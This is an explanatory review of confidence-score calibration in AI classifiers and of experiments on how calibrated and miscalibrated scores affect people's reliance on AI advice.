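# Do an AI system's uncorrected confidence scores help or hinder appropriate reliance on it?

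## Confidence scores, calibration and appropriate reliance

Many AI systems that advise people attach a confidence score to each answer, a number or phrase meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. A program that reads chest X-rays may mark an image "pneumonia, 92%", a program that screens loan applications may mark one "will repay, 71%", and a chatbot may write that it is fairly sure. The person who receives the answer still has to decide whether to act on it, and the score seems to be exactly the information they need.

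An uncorrected confidence score reaches the user as the model produced it. Correcting scores means comparing earlier ones with actual results and rescaling them so that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Researchers disagree about how uncorrected scores affect the people who read them. Some hold that these scores mislead, and some that any score makes people check less. Others reply that even a badly scaled score carries useful information, or that the main task is to fit the score to the person reading it. Part of this disagreement is about human behaviour, but a good part arises because studies use the same names for different measurements.

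### Where the score comes from

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A neural-network classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit, which can take any size. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

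Suppose a network given a photograph of a skin lesion computes logits of 3 for "harmless mole", 1 for "melanoma" and 0 for "wart". The exponentials of these logits are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8. Dividing each by the sum gives 84%, 11% and 4%, and the screen shows "harmless mole, 84%".

This calculation doesn't take into account how often the network is right. The score depends on how far apart the logits are, so doubling every logit raises the score on this photograph to 98%, and halving every logit lowers it to 63%. Neither change affects the network's accuracy, because the same logit remains the largest on every photograph and the network gives the same answer.

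Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) suggested in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this probably contributes to overconfidence. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by pushing its probabilities towards 100%, but the extra confidence is not justified on new examples. In one training run on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the network's probabilities got worse late in training, as measured by the loss on test images, even though its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point to later theoretical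 work on simpler models in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match, over many cases, between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Write Ŷ for the system's answer, Y for the truth and P̂ for the score. Calibration is perfect when

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

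If a system is calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it marks 80% should be right. If only 65 are, the system is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are, it is underconfident. A system can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts 60% where the true frequency is 50%, and 90% where the true frequency is 99%. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so a single right or wrong answer can't refute a score of 80%.

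The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the cases:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and confₘ is the bin's average confidence score. For example, if 65% of 60 answers given with 90% confidence are correct, and 45% of 40 answers given with 60% confidence are correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 15% = 21%.

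The ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Suppose an AI gives half its answers a confidence of 61% and gets 71% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 69% and gets 59% of them right. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 60% to 70%, the errors cancel, and the ECE is zero. With twenty, the two halves fall in separate bins and the ECE is 10%. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), lists this sensitivity among the reasons why calibration is hard to measure. Small differences in ECE between two systems therefore deserve little weight.

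Discrimination is a separate virtue: how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(S_right > S_wrong) + ½ P(S_right = S_wrong)

An AUC of 0.5 means the score is no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one.

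A score can be well calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. An AI that is right on 70 of 100 cases and marks every answer 70% has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, so its scores can't help a doctor decide which answers to double-check. If the AI instead marks its 70 right answers 99% and its 30 wrong answers 95%, its AUC is 1, but its ECE is about 28% or 29%, depending on the bins. A doctor who knew this pattern could treat 95% as a warning and catch every mistake, but one who took the scores at face value would accept every answer.

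Real classifiers come close to both extremes. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, a preprint, compared 21 classifiers on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. On one ECE-type measure, the method with the best average rank ignores the input and always predicts the overall frequency of the outcome. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, then sorted the same classifiers by calibration and discrimination. Discrimination here is between the two possible outcomes, whereas the AUC above compares right answers with wrong ones. XGBoost, a widely used method built from decision trees, ranked above the median on discrimination but failed a statistical test of calibration in 96.7% of 150 runs. Manokhin concedes that the test mainly detects a mismatch between the average prediction and the average outcome, so it can miss errors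 that cancel out.

### Correcting a score

The simplest correction for a neural network is temperature scaling. The developer takes a calibration set, meaning cases with known answers that the network did not train on, runs the network on them and keeps the logits. The next step is to find one positive number T, the temperature, and to divide every logit by it before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

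The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the calibration set, then uses the same T for all new cases. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them further apart. With T = 2, the skin lesion's logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the score drops from 84% to 63%.

The answer is still "harmless mole". Dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which of them is largest, so temperature scaling doesn't change the answer or the accuracy at any temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear correction of the logits with this guarantee. When there are just two classes, temperature scaling also keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so discrimination is unchanged.

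T is easy to find because it has a single best value as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If the network makes none, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, and the correction pushes every score towards 100%. This can happen just because the calibration set is too small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a safeguard.

Platt scaling is older. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, a kind of classifier that produces no probabilities of its own. It applies to problems with two classes, where the model computes a single logit z for "yes" and the uncorrected probability is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The developer again takes a calibration set, but now fits two numbers, a and b, so as to minimise the same loss:

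q = σ(a × z + b)

The factor a stretches or shrinks the logits, and b shifts all of them up or down. If the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, a case with a logit of 2 goes from 88% to 67%, and its answer remains "yes". A case with a logit of 0.4 goes from 60% to 48%, so the shift changes its answer to "no" if the cut-off is 50%. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero and a equal to 1/T.

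Rescaling cannot add discrimination. If a model gives the same probabilities to a case it gets right and a case it gets wrong, any function of those probabilities also gives both cases the same score. Berta and colleagues point out that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace all its scores with the overall frequency, which discards the information in them. They therefore judge corrections by the Brier score rather than ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and it improves when a correction repairs calibration and worsens when it destroys discrimination.

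### How well current classifiers are calibrated

The 2017 paper did much to make overconfidence the standard criticism of neural networks. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% for a small network of 1990s design. Temperature scaling reduced the large network's ECE to 1.3%. Across their datasets, the uncorrected ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. These networks belong to an earlier generation, and findings from 2025 and 2026 are much more mixed.

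*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly, with an ECE of 9.4%, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly, with an ECE of 3.8%. The newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, as in the 2017 findings, but this time they were underconfident rather than overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

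The results differed again on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. Correcting the confidence scores worked about as well on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but helped less on breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. None of the networks in the study is newer than 2023, so even this evidence lags behind the systems now in use.

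Confidence scores often need less correction when predictions are based on tabular data, as many are in finance and health care. Berta and colleagues tested dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. Uncorrected scores did better than about half of the corrections on classical two-class tabular tasks, but better than fewer than a fifth on vision tasks. The best correction improved the Brier score by an average of 0.0036 on the tabular tasks, with a margin of error as large as the gain, and by about 0.035 on the vision tasks. The vision figure comes from only 13 experiments, some of them with networks from the 2010s, and the benchmark leaves out language models.

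Correction can also do harm. In tests by Manokhin and Grønhaug, Platt scaling improved the log-loss (another name for the negative log-likelihood) in only 49.8% of instances, and it tended to hurt the strongest recent models. Some of this harm may come from the smaller training set, since cases were set aside for calibration, rather than from the rescaling itself. The two researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. The need for correction varies even between similar models. CatBoost and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, but CatBoost failed the calibration test in 40% of runs, while XGBoost failed it in nearly all.

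Some newer models are fairly well calibrated before any correction. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) reports testing TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, on numerical summaries that other networks had made of their inputs. TabPFN's uncorrected expected calibration error (ECE) was about as low as that of rival classifiers after temperature scaling, and temperature scaling lowered TabPFN's ECE further.

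An uncorrected confidence score is one that nobody has adjusted, and it may or may not be accurate. To find out whether a particular system's scores are too high or too low, someone has to test it on the kind of cases where people will use it. Even a careful correction holds only for cases like those in the calibration set, which is a serious limitation when the system is used on unfamiliar cases.

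### Appropriate reliance

How people use a confidence score ultimately matters more than the qualities described above. Overreliance (which some studies call misuse) means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance (or disuse) means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference, which requires avoiding both errors.

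To observe reliance, experimenters commonly ask a person for an answer, show the AI's answer and then ask for a final decision. When only one of the two initial answers is right, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classes giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one as overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer after seeing the AI's right one as underreliance. The person may instead end up with the right answer, either by keeping their own or by switching to the AI's. If the person and the AI agree from the start, the final decision doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI, since they would have given that answer anyway.

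How much people rely on an AI is therefore a poor guide to how well they rely on it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. With that same amount of reliance, the joint decisions are 100% correct if people overrule the AI exactly when it is wrong, but only 33.3% correct if they overrule it only when it is right.

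*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Most people care about that result, but it doesn't show whether people rely on the AI too much or too little. Two groups can reach the same accuracy when one accepts too much bad advice and the other rejects too much good advice, and a designer would want to treat the two groups differently.

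Studies define appropriate reliance differently, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) observes, and one difference affects how to read the evidence: whether reliance is judged on each case or across cases of the same kind. Suppose that on some kind of case the AI is right 85% of the time and a doctor 70%, and the doctor cannot tell in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong. It is then sensible for the doctor to follow the AI every time, even though this means accepting a wrong answer in 15 of every 100 cases, some of which a case-by-case count will record as overreliance. A more useful standard is whether people follow the AI on the kinds of case where it is more accurate than they are, and their own judgement elsewhere. Counts of individual errors are evidence of this, but they will never reach zero.

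The phrase "trust calibration" also causes confusion. It refers to how well a person's trust in a system matches how far the system deserves it, whereas score calibration is a property of the model's numbers that an analyst can check from past answers without studying users. A nurse who has learned to disregard inflated scores may therefore have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated system. Another who distrusts all computers may trust an excellent system too little. Trust is an attitude that influences reliance, which is behaviour.

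### Three comparisons and a worked example

Experiments on confidence scores make one of three comparisons, and each informs a different decision. Comparing uncorrected scores with no scores helps a designer who has only the raw scores decide whether to display them. Comparing uncorrected scores with corrected ones shows how much a designer who will display scores anyway can gain by correcting them first. Comparing corrected scores with no scores shows whether people benefit from seeing sound scores. A result for one comparison does not carry over to the others. For example, if people decide better with corrected scores than with uncorrected ones, they would not necessarily decide better with the uncorrected scores hidden.

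An invented example shows how the comparisons can give different results. A person is right on 70% of cases of every kind and follows the AI whenever its score exceeds 70%. Out of 100 cases, the AI gives 60 a high score and 40 a low score. The three rows below differ in the scores the AI shows and in how often it is right. The last four columns give the number of right decisions out of 100.

| The AI's scores | 60 high cases: score / truly right | 40 low cases: score / truly right | ECE | No score, own answer always | No score, AI's answer always | Uncorrected scores | Corrected scores |
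|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% / 65% | 60% / 45% | 21% | 70 | 57 | 67 | 70 |
| Underconfident | 65% / 85% | 55% / 60% | 14% | 70 | 75 | 70 | 79 |
| Overconfident, without effect | 95% / 80% | 60% / 55% | 11% | 70 | 70 | 76 | 76 |

With the overconfident scores, the person sees 90% on the 60 high-confidence cases, follows the AI and gets 39 right. On the 40 low-confidence cases, the person uses their own judgement and gets 28 right, for a total of 67. Correcting the scores lowers the 90% to 65%. The person then uses their own judgement on all 100 cases and gets 70 right.

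The underconfident scores are both below 70%, so the person ignores the AI and gets 70 answers right. Correction raises the high score to 85%. The person now follows the AI in the high-score cases and gets 51 right, plus 28 in the low-score cases, for a total of 79.

In the last row, the AI is overconfident by 15 points on the high cases, but correcting its score doesn't change the result. The person follows the AI whether the score is 95% (uncorrected) or 80% (corrected), so the total is 48 + 28 = 76 either way.

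Miscalibration changes a decision only when it moves the score across the person's threshold. ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, regardless of where that threshold lies. In the table, miscalibration reduces the number of right answers by three at the largest ECE, by nine at a smaller one, and not at all at an ECE of 11%.

Whether showing the uncorrected score helps also depends on what the person would have done without it. With the overconfident score, someone who would otherwise have worked alone drops from 70 to 67, while someone who would have accepted every answer rises from 57 to 67. With the underconfident score, the first person loses nothing and the second drops from 75 to 70. The result of an experiment that compares uncorrected scores with no scores therefore depends partly on how people use the system when they see no score.

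The threshold also differs from person to person. Someone who is right on only 60% of cases should follow the AI on the high cases in the first row, where it is right 65% of the time. The inflated score of 90% leads them to do so, and they get 39 answers right instead of 36. The same inflated score leaves the better judge with three fewer right answers. All this assumes that people know how accurate they are and compare the score with that figure every time, which real users may not do.

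## The case that uncorrected scores mislead decision-makers

Critics of uncorrected scores argue that people take them at face value and cannot tell when a score is wrong, so inflated scores lead them to accept wrong answers and deflated scores lead them to reject right ones. On this view, someone who follows the AI whenever its score exceeds their own chance of being right is behaving sensibly, and does badly only because the score is wrong. The critics' remedy is to correct the scores before anyone sees them.

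### A ten-point shift in the score

The cleanest evidence comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They later retitled the paper, and the figures here are from the 2024 version. They recruited 126 people online and randomly assigned 42 to each of three groups. Each participant looked at a photo and judged whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer.

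The "AI" was a script with answers and scores fixed in advance. It was right on 70% of the photos in every group, and only the scores differed. They averaged 60% in the underconfident group, 70% in the calibrated group and 80% in the overconfident group, with individual scores varying by up to 15 points from the average. After ten practice photos and a questionnaire, each person judged 30 more photos, without ever learning which answers were right.

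| Group | Average score | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident | 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

The gain is the difference between a person's first and final answers. Both miscalibrated groups gained about five points less than the calibrated group, and both differences were statistically significant. The differences were moderate, since people typically differed from their group's average by about eight points.

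Li and colleagues define the rates in the other three columns as percentages of "tasks", but the numbers only fit together if each rate has a different base. Adoption seems to be the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer, and misuse the share of those switches that ended on a wrong answer. Disuse appears to be the share of the 21 photos the AI got right on which the person did not switch. It therefore includes photos that the person had already got right and had no need to switch on.

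A disuse rate of 73% doesn't mean that people rejected 73% of the good advice. Without the AI, people got 65.1% of these photos right on average. If that also held for the 21 photos the AI got right, each person started out wrong on about seven of them. The calibrated group took the AI's right answer on 5.7 of those seven, and the underconfident group on only 3.5. On that assumption, lowering the score by ten points raised the rejection of useful advice from roughly a quarter to roughly a half.

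By the same arithmetic, people in the overconfident group switched to the right answer on 5.6 photos each, almost exactly as many as in the calibrated group. But they also gave up about 3.5 right answers for wrong ones, compared with 2.1 in the calibrated group. These figures assume that people changed their answers only to agree with the AI. A plausible reason the extra trust brought no more right answers is that people who are unsure of a photo will switch at a score of 70% anyway, so a score of 80% mainly wins over people who were sure of their answer, often rightly.

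A gap of ten points is realistic, though at the high end of what Guo and colleagues typically found in uncorrected networks. But the experiment also tested the gap where it could do the most harm. People alone were right about 65% of the time, and the average score was just below that in one group and above it in the other two. A shift of ten points could therefore move many scores across people's thresholds for relying on the AI.

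Li and colleagues also used "calibrated" in a weaker sense than usual, requiring only that the average score match overall accuracy, not that scores match accuracy at every level. A system whose scores are spread evenly from 55% to 85%, and which is right 70% of the time at every score, would meet their definition despite being off by 15 points at both ends. They do not say whether scores were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so how well the scores separated the two is unknown. But if the scores varied in the same way in each group, the groups differed only by a uniform shift, which correction can remove.

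### Whether people noticed

Before the 30 main photos, participants read what it means for an AI to be underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and chose which described theirs. Only 28.6% of the underconfident group and 26.2% of the overconfident group chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right. Trust in the scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.9 in both groups and 5.1 in the calibrated group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

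The result is less surprising than it sounds, because people had seen only ten photos and no correct answers. They could only compare the AI's answers with their own guesses. Even someone who knew all the answers would have struggled to tell an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, because the better AI will still get seven or fewer right in about one in three sets of ten. Telling the two apart reliably takes more than a hundred checked answers. Outside the laboratory, many users never check that many, and the outcome of a loan or a diagnosis may arrive months later or not at all.

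This supports the claim that people can't tell when scores are miscalibrated, but it limits what the experiment shows about people who do get feedback, some of whom may learn to discount the scores. Awareness of the miscalibration isn't enough by itself either. When Li and colleagues told people about it in a second experiment, most recognised it, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

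To decide whether to follow a score of 80%, a person has to compare it with their self-confidence, meaning how sure they are of their own answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence drifts towards the confidence the AI expresses. The shift can persist after the AI is gone, although feedback on right and wrong answers reduces it. An inflated score may therefore distort the self-confidence that people would use to check it, which is another reason they may fail to notice the inflation.

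### How the errors account for the loss

In the experiment, miscalibrated scores lowered the gain in accuracy. To find out how, Li and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits a treatment's effect into a part that occurs through some measured intermediate step and a part that does not. Here the treatment is the overconfident score, the outcome is the gain in accuracy, and the intermediate steps are misuse and adoption.

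The calculation multiplies two quantities for each step. One, a, is how much the treatment changes the step. The other, b, is how much the outcome changes with each unit of the step when the treatment and the other step stay the same. The whole effect is then

total effect = direct effect + (a₁ × b₁) + (a₂ × b₂)

Misuse was 13 points higher in the overconfident group than in the calibrated group, and each extra point of misuse was associated with a loss of about half a point of accuracy, so the effect through misuse was −6.23 points. Adoption was also nearly 13 points higher. With misuse held fixed, each extra point of adoption was associated with a gain of about a quarter of a point of accuracy, so the effect through adoption was +2.85 points. The remaining, direct effect was −1.31 points and not distinguishable from zero. Apart from rounding, the three effects add up to the total accuracy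 loss of 4.68 points.

The positive figure for adoption makes sense if misuse means the share of switches that end badly. When that share stays the same, more switching helps because most of the AI's answers are right. The overconfident score made people switch more, but it also made a larger share of their switches bad, and the resulting harm was much larger than the small benefit of more switching.

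For the underconfident group, the analysis used disuse instead of misuse. Disuse accounted for a loss of 9.08 points. Lower adoption accounted for a gain of 3.20 points, because people who switched answers less often also switched to wrong answers less often. The direct effect was again close to zero.

Li and colleagues conclude that misuse and disuse, together with adoption, "fully mediate" the harm, but their analysis doesn't support so strong a claim. Accuracy rises when people switch to right answers and falls when they switch from right answers to wrong ones, so misuse and disuse are nearly components of the outcome rather than independent causes of it, and should be expected to account for the loss. The analysis does confirm that the two kinds of miscalibration cause harm through opposite errors, as the position predicts. It cannot show why people made those errors, because the experiment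 randomised the scores and not the intermediate steps.

### Confident labels on wrong answers

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at a major AI conference in 2026, reports much larger differences. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five answer choices each. People solved each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a scripted AI and could revise their answer. The advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, still much better than the roughly 26% that participants in a pilot study had solved alone.

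The screen described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident instead of giving a percentage. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because people disagree about what a given percentage means. Earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence in one case and medium in another. On eight puzzles the label matched whether the advice was right, with right advice labelled high and wrong advice labelled low. On seven puzzles it was the reverse, and the other five had a medium label.

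Accuracy rose by 20 points between the first and final answers on puzzles with matching labels, but by only 2 points on puzzles with mismatched labels.

Fregosi and colleagues also measured two biases. Automation bias concerns people who began with the right answer and then saw wrong advice:

automation bias = odds(ended wrong) / odds(ended right)

Conservatism bias concerns people who began with a wrong answer and then saw right advice:

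conservatism bias = odds(stayed wrong) / odds(ended right)

The odds of a pattern are its frequency p divided by 1 − p. Automation bias measures overreliance, and conservatism bias measures underreliance. For both, a value of 1 means that the harmful response was as common as the good one, and lower values are better.

Automation bias was 0.14 when confidence labels matched the accuracy of the advice and 0.46 when they didn't. About one person in eight gave up a right answer when the wrong advice had a low-confidence label, and about three in ten did when it had a high-confidence label. Conservatism bias rose from 0.54 with matching labels to 6.29 with mismatched ones. A little over a third of people kept a wrong answer when the right advice had a high-confidence label, but more than four in five did when the label was low. Underconfidence did more damage than overconfidence here, although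 most warnings about AI concern its overconfidence.

The last measure, appropriate reliance, is the share of all cases in which the person does one of four things: finishes with the right answer despite wrong advice, switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, becomes more confident when both agree on the right answer, or becomes less confident when both are wrong throughout. Appropriate reliance was 0.47 with matching labels and 0.25 with mismatched ones. The measure combines changes of mind with changes of confidence, so it isn't comparable with measures that count only decisions.

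Psychologists have long observed that people take a human adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, especially when they have no better evidence. They call this the confidence heuristic. The puzzle results fit that pattern. Participants also rated advice with a high label as more useful (2.48 on a scale from 1 to 4) than advice with a low label (1.87). Whether the label matched the answer made far less difference, with ratings of 2.21 and 2.09. A developer who goes by users' ratings would therefore have a reason to inflate the scores. Li and colleagues also worry that whoever controls the score could use it to steer people into choices that harm them.

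Fregosi and colleagues interpret the small difference in usefulness between matched and mismatched labels as a sign that people sense the mismatch without being told. If so, people are slightly better at detecting bad scores than this position holds. But the difference is only 0.12 points and comes from comparing two different sets of puzzles, so it is weak evidence that people sense the mismatch.

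### Calibration or discrimination

In the experiment, a single answer counts as "calibrated" when its label matches its correctness, but calibration ordinarily describes groups of answers. The 18-point contrast between matched and mismatched labels is therefore not strong evidence for correcting scores.

Suppose an AI's "high" answers are right 80% of the time, its "low" answers are right 40% of the time, and its users know this. Its scores are perfectly calibrated. Yet two of every ten high answers will be wrong and four of every ten low answers will be right, so six of those 20 answers would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. No correction could remove these cases, because they result from the scores' limited ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling cannot improve.

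Fregosi and colleagues come close to saying this themselves when they equate their miscalibrated scores with what psychologists call poor metacognitive sensitivity. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers define that sensitivity as the ability to assign confidence scores that reliably distinguish correct from incorrect predictions, which is the same thing as discrimination.

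The definition also builds the direction of the result into the design. Automation bias can arise only when the advice is wrong, and wrong advice counts as miscalibrated exactly when it has a high label. Comparing miscalibrated with calibrated advice on this measure is thus the same as comparing high labels with low ones, and the published figures bear this out:

| | Matching label | Mismatched label | High label | Medium label | Low label |
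|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The automation bias figures for matching and low labels are identical, as are those for mismatched and high labels. For conservatism bias, the figures for matching labels are nearly the same as those for high labels, and the figures for mismatched labels are nearly the same as those for low labels, because right advice counts as miscalibrated when its label is low. The figures for both biases therefore reflect a single finding, that people follow advice more readily when its label is high than when it is low. Anyone who pays attention to the labels at all will do better when they match the answers than when they don't.

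That finding is informative, because people could have ignored the labels, and then neither bias would have changed. It also shows that a confident label can overturn a right answer in about three cases out of ten. But the difference between 20 and 2 points does not measure the benefit of correcting an AI's scores.

The labels in this experiment were almost uninformative. Only 8 of the 15 high or low labels matched whether the answer was right, which is barely better than chance. Correction would have given all 15 answers about the same middling score, because those labelled high and those labelled low were right about equally often. The closest comparison in the data is the five puzzles with medium labels, where appropriate reliance was 0.43, compared with about 0.37 for the 15 with high or low labels. If that comparison is fair, correction would have helped, but by much less than the headline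 contrast suggests.

Comparing the medium labels with the others may not be fair, because they appeared on different puzzles. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so any difference in difficulty gets mixed up with the effect of the label. There is a hint of this in the table, where automation bias (giving in to wrong advice) was 0.07 for medium labels and 0.14 for low ones. If labels alone drove behaviour, the medium figure should have been higher. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend random ordering in future studies. The narrow margins of error around their results reflect the 184 people, not the handful of puzzles in each set, and other puzzles might give quite different figures.

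### Corrected scores or no scores

Both experiments provide evidence on whether to correct a score, but not on whether to hide it, because neither had a group that received the AI's advice without any indication of confidence. Li and colleagues tested correction better, because all their groups saw equally accurate advice with different average scores. Their result suggests that removing a ten-point error from the score raises accuracy by about five points when people and the AI are about equally good at the task.

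The results also contain no evidence that hiding the uncorrected scores would have helped. Every group in the city experiment became more accurate, including the two with bad scores. Someone who ignored the AI would have gained nothing, and someone who always followed it would have reached 70% accuracy, about five points above the average for people working alone. The groups shown underconfident and overconfident scores gained 6.5 and 7.2 points on average, slightly more than they would have gained by always following the AI. People who saw the advice without scores might have gained more or less than that, depending on how well they chose between the AI's answers and their own. Li and colleagues mention hiding the scores as one possible response, but they object that it would lose the benefits of communicating uncertainty.

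Settling that question requires a design like the one Tejeda Lemus et al. describe in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*. They used real classifiers at three levels of accuracy, one well below human accuracy and another close to it, and showed the AI's confidence to only some participants.

The other gap is that both the city-photo and logic-puzzle studies gave scripted advice to members of the public who had nothing at stake. People could solve only 26% of the logic puzzles, and guessing among five answers would get 20% right, so they had little to rely on except the label. A radiologist reading a scan has far more to go on, and might override a confident mistake that would fool an amateur. Li and colleagues suggest that people may also decide more cautiously in medicine or the military, where errors can do serious harm, and that miscalibrated scores might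 then carry greater risks. A cautious doctor might resist inflated scores but be more likely to dismiss good advice when the score is too low.

Scripted scores also differ from a working model's scores, which are rarely off by a uniform ten points. A real classifier may be overconfident on one kind of patient and underconfident on another, and its scores usually carry some information about which answers are right. An experiment that removes that information or holds it constant can measure how strongly people react to a score, but not how much worse their decisions would be without a real model's scores.

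## The case that confidence scores reduce checking

A separate objection to confidence scores concerns what people stop doing once they have one. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 92%" may look at the X-ray less closely than a doctor who sees only "pneumonia". The argument has four steps:

1. People treat an adviser's confidence as a sign that the adviser is right.
2. Checking an answer takes effort, which people would rather save.
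3. People therefore check answers with high scores less.
4. If the scores are overconfident, many of the answers that people check least are wrong.

A heuristic cue is a signal that people use as a shortcut instead of examining the case. The first three steps don't depend on calibration, so people could also treat a corrected score as a cue. Only the last step requires a score that is too high.

Even if all four steps are true, the score can still help. Take the overconfident system from the earlier worked example. It gives 60 of its 100 answers a score of 90%, and 21 of those are wrong. It gives the other 40 a score of 60%, and 22 of those are wrong. Suppose its user has time to check 40 answers, and a check always exposes a mistake. Without scores, the user has to pick answers at random and finds about 17 of the 43 mistakes. With scores, the user can check the 40 low-score answers and find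 22. The inflated scores help here, although the 21 mistakes that remain are all in answers scored 90%.

But suppose that seeing 90% so often persuades the user that 20 checks are enough. Those 20 checks find only 11 mistakes, fewer than the user would have found without scores. The break-even point is about 31 checks, so the scores do harm if they reduce checking by more than about a fifth. To test whether they reduce it that much, an experiment must measure checking and include a group that sees no scores, and none of the AI experiments below does both.

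### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from research on human advisers. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable, and in the last experiment it also affected how many correct predictions students thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone attributed the results to the confidence heuristic.

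This heuristic is sensible among people who want each other to succeed. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) paired people who had a shared financial interest in identifying a target, such as a face, but gave only one of them good information about it. The results supported the idea that knowledge makes people confident and that their confidence persuades others, and the effect was much larger when the targets were geometric shapes. The Conversation's article about the research, *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, mentions a game theory proof that people end up believing the right answers if everyone speaks with confidence proportional to how sure they are and is swayed by others in proportion to those others' confidence. An uncorrected AI score may not meet the first of these conditions.

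People can abandon the heuristic when they learn an adviser's record. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, most of them students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs. An invented adviser then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence percentage, and participants could revise their estimates. Confident advisers averaged 95% and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, one confident and one unconfident adviser always gave the right range, while the other two were always two to four ranges out. Participants saw the true weight after each photograph. Confidence made the accurate adviser more credible, but participants gave low ratings to the adviser who was confident and wrong.

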